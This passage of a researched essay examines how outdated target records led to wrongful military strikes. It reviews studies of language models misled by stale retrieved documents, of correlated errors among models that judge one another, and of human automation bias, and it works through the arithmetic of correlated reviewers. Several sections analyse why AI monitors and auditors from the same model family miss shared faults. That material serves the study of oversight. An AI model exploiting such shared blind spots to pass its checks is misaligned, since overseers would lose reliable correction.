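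Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use, and the military has brought more public information into targeting. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. An analyst who uses it to discover a school must also get the original entry changed, or the discovery may be overlooked, as the 2019 note was.

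## Experiments on models with outdated documents and the people who check them

Experiments can change one thing at a time, whereas an inquiry into a strike concerns a single decision that nobody can rerun with a newer database or a more suspicious reviewer. Researchers have given language models outdated text, had models grade one another's answers, and asked people to identify aircraft with advice from a supposed AI. These studies used encyclopedia articles, medical guidance, exam questions and pictures of planes rather than target records, so their results are better evidence of how shared errors arise than of how often such errors would occur in a military headquarters.

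### Models that look things up

Developers train a language model on text collected before a certain date, so its knowledge becomes outdated. Many systems compensate with retrieval, in which a search program finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The language model in Maven similarly depends on supplied documents when it summarises a file.

The search usually ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, which is a poor guide to whether they are current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the time limit almost equally well, so this ranking does not reliably put the new one first.

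In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models answer questions when given both outdated and current versions of a text. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and generated questions about those facts. They tested three publicly downloadable models on 10,000 of the questions. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so a model's overall score is the percentage it got right minus the percentage it got wrong.

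The largest of the three models was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. It scored 88 when it read one current passage and six irrelevant ones. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant passage with one that gave the outdated version of the fact, its score fell to 64, and its share of wrong answers rose from 5 to 16 percent. The two smaller models' scores fell from 81 to 49 and from 70 to 33.

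This happened even though every passage carried the date of its last edit, and the models were given the current date and instructed to prefer the newest information. When the models received only the current and outdated passages, their scores depended heavily on the order. The large Llama scored 84 with the newer passage first and 61 with the older one first. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored only 8 with the newer passage first, but 62 with it last. The order would have made little difference if the models had reliably compared the dates.

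Giving recent documents priority in the search cut the chance of finding an outdated document among the top five results from 88 to 50 percent, but it also cut the chance of finding a current one from 87 to 70 percent.

The closest parallel to Minab is a search that returns the old version of a document and misses the new one. The models often gave confident wrong answers in that situation. They admitted more often that they did not know when the search returned no relevant passage, so for models like these an outdated record can be worse than no record.

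These were fairly small models from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. The old and new passages also came from versions of the same article and were nearly identical, which probably made them harder to tell apart than documents by different authors.

A stronger model may already know the right answer, but an outdated document can still mislead it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases of changed official guidance in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They asked a model each question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document and counted how often the answer was no longer right.

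When the document had a neutral heading that gave its year, it overturned 30 percent of a small Llama model's correct medical answers and 37 percent of a small Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model already knew raised the rates to 66 and 75 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the questions correctly without the document, but the document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. That test probably used the same instruction.

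Companies have good reason to tell a model to follow a document, even though it may seem unfair to then count it as an error when the model does so. They usually want answers based on their own files rather than on what the model learned in training. An analyst who has to use the authoritative target database is in a similar position.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date guidance instead, six open models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including almost all of those they had previously got wrong. Because the models tended to follow the document they were given, their answers improved with current guidance and got worse with outdated guidance.

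Each document in this test contained little more than a year and a recommended action. A real file would contain more clues to its age and more material that made it look authoritative. Another model graded most of the answers, but its grades matched human judgments on 185 of 200 sampled responses.

### Dates, expiry notes and conflicts

Ahmed and colleagues separately tested whether dates help models recognize outdated advice. They chose 50 pieces of guidance for which official sources showed when the old advice stopped applying. Each model read the same old document twice, once with a question dated while the advice was still valid and once with a question dated after it had lapsed. A model that used the dates correctly should have given the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

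With dates alone, the rate of old answers fell by only 12 percentage points in a large Qwen model and 14 points in the large Llama. When the researchers added a note stating when the advice had stopped applying, the Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The Llama switched in 47 cases when the note was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

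The models did poorly with dates alone partly because dates do not show whether advice has changed. If a document dates from 2015 and the question from 2022, a model needs other information to tell whether the advice changed in between. Much old advice is still good, just as most old target records still describe their sites correctly.

This also limits the use of expiry notes, because somebody must know about a change before they can write a note about it. At Minab, a note that a building had stopped being a naval facility in 2016 would probably have worked very well, with or without AI, but an analyst who knew about the change could have corrected the record instead.

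Some document dates can make matters worse. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (October 2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues tested the date on which a system collects a document, which doesn't show when its contents last changed. In one example, an older web page gives an ice hockey player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets and a newer page gives it as the Boston Bruins. The model saw both pages with their edit dates and had to name the player's team on a particular day in July 2025.

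The researchers then labelled one page as collected on that day and the other as collected a day later. Swapping these labels changes neither the text nor the edit dates, so it should not affect accuracy. But on 595 Wikipedia pages, five open models were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older page had the collection date that matched the question. One large Qwen model's accuracy fell from 77 to 28 percent. Most of the additional errors were outdated answers. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the instructions told the models not to choose by collection date.

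A target record can look recent for a similar reason, when an analyst renews the entry without learning anything new about the site.

Newer models did much better. On the same 128 pages, swapping the labels changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by less than three points, which could easily be chance. Reasoning before answering may partly explain the difference, since it reduced the loss in one open model from 30 points to 11. But both newer models always reason to some extent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from their other advantages.

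Oh and colleagues assigned the collection dates themselves, and most of the effect disappeared when both dates were months after the day in question. Their figures do not show how often a working system would make this mistake. The models also had the correct page every time, but the officers who approved the Minab target apparently did not.

A model that receives conflicting documents could tell the user about the conflict. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gathered 458 questions with about nine search results each. Annotators categorized each question by whether its results disagreed and why. For 62 questions, some results were outdated. Other disagreements came from differing opinions or from sources that answered slightly different questions. Five models chose the right category for 53 to 65 percent of the questions.

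The models were better at answering the questions than at explaining the conflict in each one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably to 74 percent of the questions with outdated or false sources. When the researchers told it what kind of conflict each question involved, the figure rose only to 80 percent.

The test counted a response to an outdated source as suitable if it gave the newest answer, and mentioning the older one was optional. A model could therefore do well while discarding a source without saying so. That is fine for someone who wants to know how many planets astronomers have found, but a person reviewing a target needs to know about the disagreement, because it is a reason to look at the building again. The captain of the USS Guardian learned that his charts disagreed only because he could see both. If a search returns only the outdated record, even a perfect conflict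 detector will find no conflict.

### Models checking models

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first. This works best if the two make different mistakes, which is hard to measure because two models can agree often simply because both are accurate. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 percent of the questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models' choices matched 60 percent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question,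 the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models tended to make more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or were built on the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

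Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Exam writers try to make certain wrong options tempting, and people who had never met would also choose those more often than chance. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This could matter most for the best models, which make few real errors. The comparison with random choice therefore probably overstates how much of the correlation comes from the models, although the questions do not explain why models from the same company are more alike.

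Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This judge model scored less accurate models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also scored more accurate models too low, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

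similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Both will be right 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Both will be wrong 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and in a third of those cases they will choose the same wrong option by chance, which adds 1.3 points. The expected agreement is therefore about 65 percent. If the models actually agree on 80 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A similarity of 0 would mean they agree no more often than expected from their accuracy, and 1 would mean they always agree.

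CAPA also accounts for confidence. A model usually assigns a probability to each option, so the observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Two models nearly undecided between A and B therefore count as similar even if one slightly prefers A and the other B.

The researchers had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. The Llama had been more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen's 41.

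All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks was substantial, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove that similarity caused the high marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

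They also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models made more similar errors. These models date from early 2025 or before. If the pattern holds for newer ones, a second opinion from another leading model is less useful than that model's accuracy suggests. It may still help, because a more accurate pair of models makes fewer errors in total.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. This pattern was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for the gap in accuracy.

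### People checking models

Most experiments on human review test whether people trust a machine too much. In the best-known military example, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, practised on five pictures, and then judged ten more under time pressure.

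After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The adviser was supposedly either an AI or a human analyst, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time.

People changed their answers slightly more often when the picture was harder or the adviser was thoroughly tested, and less often when they had done well in practice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most.

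Switching was sometimes right, because some of the advice was correct. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. They averaged 53 percent correct in practice, when guessing would have given 50. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting a recommendation, so it is hard to call switching excessive trust.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they counted cases where someone switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one, and they used only the easier pictures, in which all three features were visible.

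The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, 6.5 percent of the time compared with 11.6 percent. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, apparently calculated on a different basis, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets were also more influenced by how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when it had been thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

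Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggested that military education and experience with AI might explain this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent right during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had better reasons to keep their first answers. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with AI between them. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that trained officers would resist bad advice about a target they could not identify on their own.

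People may also trust real systems more than the adviser in this experiment, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a target database in which nearly every entry is correct would have the same reason to stop checking.

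These studies come close to varying what the reviewer knows, but they do not isolate it. The harder pictures hid one identifying feature entirely, so participants sometimes could not work out the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. However, those rounds were also harder in other ways and always came last, so the missing information may not explain the difference.

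A more important limitation is that the researchers decided at random when the adviser would be wrong, so its errors were unrelated to the participants' own. A participant who could see the wings and tail had an independent source of information, and the adviser was no more likely to be wrong when that source was misleading. At Minab, by contrast, the software and the database reportedly contained the same mistake.

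### When a model and its reviewer read the same stale record

Shared training and shared records can both produce correlated errors, but they call for different remedies. In the exam experiments, models made the same mistakes without reading any document in common, so choosing a less similar model might help. But a stale record can mislead even reviewers with completely different training. For example, an army lawyer and a language model will both call a clinic a depot if the only file they have lists it as one.

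Ahmed and colleagues' medical results provide some evidence for this, although they did not set out to test it. Without documents, the large Llama answered 64 of the 87 questions correctly and the large Qwen answered 55, so both must have answered at least 32 of the same questions correctly. When the researchers added the outdated guidance and the instruction to follow it, the Llama kept its correct answer on only 6 questions and the Qwen on 8. Even if those 14 questions were all different and all among the 32, both models must have lost their correct answers on at least 18 questions when given the same outdated document. The true overlap is probably larger. Meta and Alibaba had trained the models separately, but this did not prevent the shared errors.

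But neither model was reviewing the other, and no people took part. None of the experiments described here compares a human reviewer who has the same outdated record as the model with one who has separate evidence.

Researchers could prepare files on buildings, some of which had changed use since their files were written. A model would read each file and recommend how to classify the building. One group of reviewers would see only the recommendation, a second would see the recommendation and the file, and a third would see the recommendation and a recent photograph of the building. The researchers would count how many wrong recommendations each group approved and how many correct ones it rejected, since a reviewer who rejects everything will also catch every error. They should also ask reviewers how confident they were, because reading the old file might make people surer of a wrong recommendation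 without helping them notice the mistake.

Stale files would have to be rare, because people who expect half the files to be wrong will examine them unusually carefully. If one file in 50 were stale and each person reviewed 100 files, a group of 300 people would make 600 judgments on stale files, which should be enough to detect a moderate difference between groups.

Using models as reviewers would be cheaper and could separate the two causes. The reviewer would be either the same model that made the recommendation or one from another company, and it would read either the same file or a newer source. If changing the model made little difference but changing the source made a large one, the shared record would be the main problem.

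## How much a second check adds when it uses the same record

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but arithmetic can show how much might depend on the reviewer's source. The examples use invented numbers because real error rates for target reviewers are not public.

Suppose a command has a list of 1,000 targets and 1 percent of the records are wrong because the sites have changed. If nobody checks, ten strikes will hit places that are not what their files describe. Now suppose three reviewers check every target, and each independently misses 10 percent of the wrong records. A wrong record gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 10 to 0.01, or one for every 100 such lists.

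Suppose ten targets are wrong because their records are wrong. Three reviewers who only reread those records will approve all ten, since a file that wrongly describes a clinic as a depot looks just like the file on a real depot. A single reviewer who phones someone in the town, and misses 10 percent of the wrong records, would approve only one of the ten.

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates is valid only if one reviewer's mistake does not make the other's more likely, and that condition fails when both rely on the same record.

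Rereading catches other errors. Suppose staff also made 20 mistakes while copying records into target files, such as mistyping coordinates. If three reviewers compared each file with the record and each independently missed 10 percent of these mistakes, an average of 0.02 mistakes would remain. The reviewers might also notice faulty reasoning, such as a planner overlooking a line in the record that said the depot had closed. But the ten outdated records would remain. If the command tested its reviewers by planting typing errors, the three together would catch 99.9 percent, but that score would not measure how well they catch outdated records.

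### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much agreement between two checks should change confidence in a claim. The new odds that the claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

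On the invented list, the odds that any one record is right are 99 to 1. A reviewer who only rereads the record is equally likely to approve whether the site is still a depot or has become a clinic. Approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 no matter how many such reviewers agree.

The reviewer with the telephone approves all the accurate records and 10 percent of the wrong ones. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1, or 10, and raises the odds that the record is accurate to 990 to 1. If this reviewer also rejected 5 percent of the accurate records by mistake, the ratio would still be 9.5, so a few false alarms take time but hardly weaken the evidence.

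An independent source can still provide almost no evidence about whether something has changed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes measurements by a company that monitors public web addresses. The company found 298 pages whose content had changed between visits, and 294 of them had the same number of bytes as before. A program that compared only page lengths would have missed almost every change, so its report of "no change" would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Similarly, a new photograph of the depot's roof would not show that the depot had become a clinic if the conversion involved no building work.

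Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of 101 would reach the correct verdict about 98 percent of the time. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that real jurors all see the same evidence, which may mislead even a perfectly competent person. As such a jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

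That limit is 99 percent on the invented list for reviewers who see only the target record. Dietrich and List also proved that some standards of "no reasonable doubt" are too high for a jury of any size to meet. Similarly, if a command required 99.9 percent confidence in what a site is, it could not reach that level by having more people reread the file.

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends on another can add any weight to it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that it sometimes can, and that the formal argument against this depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, an analyst who has worked on a country's navy for years might refuse to rely on a database that had often been wrong, so the decision to rely on it would be some evidence in its favour, but that evidence comes from experience outside the record. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning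 that approval adds no evidence, only when a reviewer is as likely to approve a false record as a true one. This describes the people who compared coordinates before the Belgrade strike quite well.

### Reviewers who share some of their mistakes

Most reviewers fall somewhere between complete independence and mere rereading. One may know the city, and another may remember an old report. Engineers who design safety equipment calculate such cases with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes it as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

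One of their examples has two pressure sensors that are supposed to back each other up. Either can break by itself. But solids can also plug the one tap that both sensors depend on, or staff can calibrate both wrongly, and then neither will detect high pressure. The beta factor, β, is the share of a sensor's failures that come from such shared causes. If each of n reviewers misses an error with probability q, the same idea gives the approximate probability that all of them miss it:

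βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes every reviewer fail together, and the second is the probability that they all fail for separate reasons. With q = 0.1, β = 0.1 and three reviewers, the result is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. If the reviewers were completely independent, it would be 0.001, so reviewers who share a tenth of their mistakes are about eleven times as likely to all fail together.

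The table applies this to the ten wrong records on the invented list and gives the expected number that would get past every reviewer.

| Number of reviewers | Unrelated mistakes | A tenth of mistakes shared | All only reread the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 10 |

When reviewers share a tenth of their mistakes, the number of errors left never falls below 0.1, however many reviewers there are. Two completely independent reviewers would reach that same level. The second reviewer provides most of the benefit, and the fourth and fifth add almost nothing.

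Ghanem and Al-Bander prove a general version of this for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditors share a weakness with the system they check, adding more of them never lowers the chance of a miss below the chance that the shared weakness causes one. If every party misses 10 percent of faults and the shared weakness accounts for more than one percentage point of that, a single auditor without the weakness does better than any number of auditors with it.

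Ghanem and Al-Bander also work through the case of a company that audits an AI system with a second system from the same model family. They assume a β of 0.90, which means the second system would catch only about 10 percent of the faults the first missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it finds, which lowers the share to 5.9 percent. They chose both values themselves, so the result illustrates their model and is not evidence about any actual audit.

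Their remark about auditors that use no AI is more relevant to target records. A simple program that applies fixed rules shares no language model with the system it audits, but if it reads the same records through the same connection, any fault in that connection affects both.

Engineers often estimate β with checklists. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The resulting β is between 0.5 and 5 percent for the units that process signals, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and the devices that act on the signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. No comparable checklist seems to exist for people who review target files, so the 10 percent in the example is only a convenient figure.

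The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every reviewer, which can be too pessimistic. A later version allows a shared cause to disable only some of them. If the third reviewer still catches half of the errors that a shared cause hides from the other two, the probability that all three fail drops from about 0.011 to about 0.006. The original model was also designed for identical devices with the same failure rate, whereas a lawyer, an imagery analyst and a computer program have different strengths.

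The biggest difficulty with outdated records is that β depends on the kind of error. Reviewers who compare a file with the database may share very few of their mistakes about mistyped digits. For a stale entry, both q and β are 1, so the formula gives a failure probability of 1. Averaging over both kinds of error would suggest moderate dependence, which is too high for mistyped digits and too low for stale entries.

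### How fast records go out of date

A simple model links the share of wrong records to their age. Assume that a site is equally likely to change its use in any month, whatever has happened there before. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If sites change at a rate of λ per year, the probability that a site has stayed the same for t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The probability that a record of age t is stale is therefore:

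1 − e^(−λt)

If 2 percent of sites changed each year, a rate invented for illustration, about 2 percent of records would be stale after one year, 18 percent after ten years and 33 percent after twenty. The last two figures are below 20 and 40 percent because some sites change more than once, and a second change does not add another stale record. Some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. If the true rate was close to 2 percent, between a fifth and a third of those entries no longer described their sites.

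Most databases contain a mixture of old and new records. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out the average for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that other people change without warning. If staff refresh every record once every I years, in a fixed rotation, then at any moment the ages of the records range evenly from zero to I. The share that is still accurate is the average of e^(−λt) over that range:

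(1/I) × ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the average stale share:

1 − (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

With λ at 2 percent, refreshing every record once a year leaves 1.0 percent of them stale on average, and refreshing once every ten years leaves 9.4 percent. When the refresh interval I is short, the stale share is close to λI/2, because the average record is half an interval old. A random list of 1,000 targets would contain about 10 wrong records with yearly refreshes, as in the opening example, and about 94 with ten-year refreshes.

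The reviewer with the telephone would reduce those 94 errors to about 9, nearly the same improvement as refreshing the whole database ten times as often. Checking only the nominated targets is probably much less work if the database holds many times more sites than anyone plans to attack. But the reviewer has to check them before the strike, when time may be short, whereas staff can maintain the database in quiet years.

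The order of updates also affects how many records are stale. If staff still update each record once a decade on average, but pick records at random instead of in turn, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula gives an accurate share of 1 / (1 + λI). In that case 16.7 percent of the records would be stale, compared with 9.4 percent under the rotation, because some records get two updates in a year while others wait for decades. Analysts who correct an entry only when they happen to need it are updating records roughly at random.

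A reviewer who has only the file can still use the age of its evidence. Suppose half the records rest on evidence that is one year old and half on evidence that is ten years old. A reviewer who rejects every ten-year-old record will approve about 54 percent of the accurate records and only 10 percent of the stale ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, although the reviewer has learned nothing new about any site. This age limit also rejects nearly half the accurate records, so it is better for deciding which targets need an independent check than for making the final decision.

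This works only if the date shows when somebody last obtained evidence about the site. If an analyst renewed a ten-year-old entry last year without new evidence, the entry looks 2 percent likely to be stale, but the true figure is 18 percent.

### Sites that change at different rates

A refinery will probably still be a refinery in ten years, but a rented office may have a new tenant. Suppose half the sites in a database change at 0.5 percent a year and half at 3.5 percent, for an average of 2 percent. After ten years without updates, about 5 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second half are stale. The overall share is 17 percent, close to the 18 percent expected if every site changed at 2 percent a year. But six out of seven stale records are in the faster-changing half, so a target list of mostly city offices would be far less accurate than the database as a whole.

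Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that updating all records equally often always leaves fewer stale than updating each in proportion to how often it changes, unless they all change at the same rate. In one of their examples, five web pages change between one and five times a day, and a search engine can make only five visits a day in total. To keep as many copies accurate as possible, it should never visit the page that changes five times a day, because that copy would be out of date again within hours and visiting another page does more good.

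Buildings change far more slowly than web pages, so the advice for them is less extreme. If records are updated once a decade on average, updating both halves equally often leaves 9.0 percent of records stale, and updating in proportion to the rate of change leaves 9.4 percent. The best schedule is between these two. It updates the offices about every 7 years and the refineries about every 18, and leaves about 7.8 percent stale, a fairly small gain.

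These schedules treat every stale record as equally bad, which makes sense for a search engine. A military database should give more weight to an entry that could lead to an attack on a school if it is out of date. The record of a building on the edge of a base in a town would be an obvious candidate for extra updates, even if such buildings rarely change.

The assumption of a steady rate is also open to doubt. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested it by collecting about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. The intervals between changes matched the model well, but four months of data on web pages is weak evidence about how buildings change over decades. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) derives averages for data that does not follow this model, so the general approach does not depend on a Poisson process, although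 the formulas above do.

Changes to military sites probably come in clusters. When an armed force gives up part of a base, several buildings may get new uses in the same month. The long-run average rate of change could be the same as if the changes were spread out, but a target list that includes the whole base would then have several errors at once. Forces may also move out of their usual buildings when they expect an attack. A rate measured in peacetime would then be too low just before a war, when planners most need it.

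A military could measure how quickly its own entries go stale with fairly little work. If analysts picked 200 ten-year-old entries at random, checked each against fresh evidence from outside the database and found 36 of them stale, the estimated rate would be 2 percent a year, give or take roughly 0.6 percentage points. Separate samples for offices, bases and industrial sites would show where the problem is worst.

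### Sources that only look separate

All these calculations treat a source as either independent or not, but reviewers often cannot tell which it is. In 1999, the two databases and the government map that repeated old information about the Chinese embassy might have looked like three separate sources.

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes without copying anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained such results by pointing out that some inputs are hard for everyone. An unmarked office block in a large city is probably such a case for imagery analysts.

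A formula from survey statistics converts n sources with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two sources. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand sources are worth no more than two independent ones. For AI models that judge answers, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured nine judges as worth about two independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten as worth about 3.5. The equivalent number of independent judges does not determine how often all the judges fail at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the panel of nine could have a β as high as 0.46 if each judge misses 10 percent of errors, but a much lower β would also fit the same correlation.

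Doubt about where sources come from can matter more than how many there are. If three documents agree with a target record, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing with a wrong record, their combined likelihood ratio is 1,000. But if the reviewer cannot trace the documents and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that all three copied the record, the probability that all three agree with a wrong record is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.2, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 5.

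One such document alone would have had a ratio of 3.6, so the other two add little. More documents would not help much either, because the ratio cannot rise above 5 while there is a one-in-five chance that all of them are copies. A phone call to somebody who has never seen the database has a ratio of 10.

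## Which independent checks would have caught these errors

An independent source helps only if it can show the specific fact that the record gets wrong. Before the Belgrade strike, reviewers used satellite pictures that were independent of the target database, but Tenet told Congress that the pictures showed no flags, seals or clear markings. A sharper picture from the same morning would probably have shown the same plain building. The record was wrong about who used the building, which nobody could see from above, although any American official who had visited the embassy could have corrected the error. At Minab, the new users had put up walls and painted a playground, so a picture could have helped a great deal.

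The table applies eight checks to four strikes. The entries are judgments, based on the public record, of whether each check would have exposed the error in time, assuming somebody acted on the result. Hindsight probably makes some of them too generous. The Kabul column covers the second attack on the Red Cross warehouses, which came ten days after the Pentagon admitted the first.

| Check | Belgrade, 1999 | Kabul, 2001 (second attack) | Kunduz, 2015 | Minab, 2026 |
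|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on records | Unlikely: the target file was only weeks old | Unknown: the record's age is not public | Unlikely: the hospital's entry was correct | Likely if expiry blocked approval; warnings alone reportedly failed |
| Fresh satellite imagery | Unlikely: nothing outside identified an embassy | Likely: the roofs had large red crosses | Unlikely: the crew was already watching the building | Likely: walls, gates and play areas were visible |
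| Automated comparison of old and new images | Unlikely: it would not show who used the building | Unknown: it is unclear when the crosses went up | Unlikely: the error did not involve a change at the hospital | Likely: the walls, gates and paint were new |
| Public maps and websites | Unknown: maps disagreed | Likely: a Pentagon press release named the site | Unlikely: the military already had the location | Likely: the school had a website and a business listing |
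| People with local knowledge | Likely: American officials had visited the embassy | Likely: Red Cross staff knew the site | Unknown: it is unclear who on the ground could see the target | Unknown: residents knew, but asking them was risky |
| Notification by the protected organisation | Unknown: it would help only if someone filed it | Unlikely: earlier notices had failed | Unlikely: the charity had already given notice | Unknown: planners might have distrusted an Iranian notice |
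| Second official database | Unlikely: the others repeated the old address | Unknown: it is unclear where officials filed the notices | Likely: the no-strike list had the right coordinates | Likely if connected: another system held the 2019 note |
| Doubt that halts approval | Likely: an officer raised one three days earlier | Unknown: no internal doubt is on record | Unknown: the crew hesitated but thought troops were in danger | Likely: an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 |

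No single check would likely have caught the error in all four cases. Most checks would probably have caught it at Minab, where the change was visible in several ways. At Kunduz the military already had the right information, so most ways of gathering more would not have helped.

### Why the results differ

An expiry date only flags records that are old. In Belgrade, the target file was new, but the embassy's entry on the list of protected sites was out of date. An expiry date on that entry might have prompted somebody to look up the embassy's address. The old entry would have had to stay on the list until somebody did, because deleting expired entries from a no-strike list also removes protection from sites that have not moved.

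In the Minab case, warnings about the age of records apparently existed. The New Arab, summarising CNN's July report, says alerts were "embedded within the Pentagon's target-development platform". The Turkish news site Harici, retelling the same report, adds that the warnings were automatic and that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If this is right, the school was approved as a target through a process that included both a warning and a human decision. To prevent the error, an expiry date would have had to block approval until somebody recorded new evidence about the site.

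Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists "periodically and more closely" (reprinted in The Business Standard). Closer review seems more important than periodic review, since staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry.

Even live imagery did not prevent the error at Kunduz, because the gunship's crew, who were watching the hospital, could not tell from the picture that it was the wrong building. In Kabul, a reviewer who checked a detailed image for the crosses on the warehouse roofs would probably have found them. The planners of the first attack presumably had images too, so perhaps nobody checked them for crosses.

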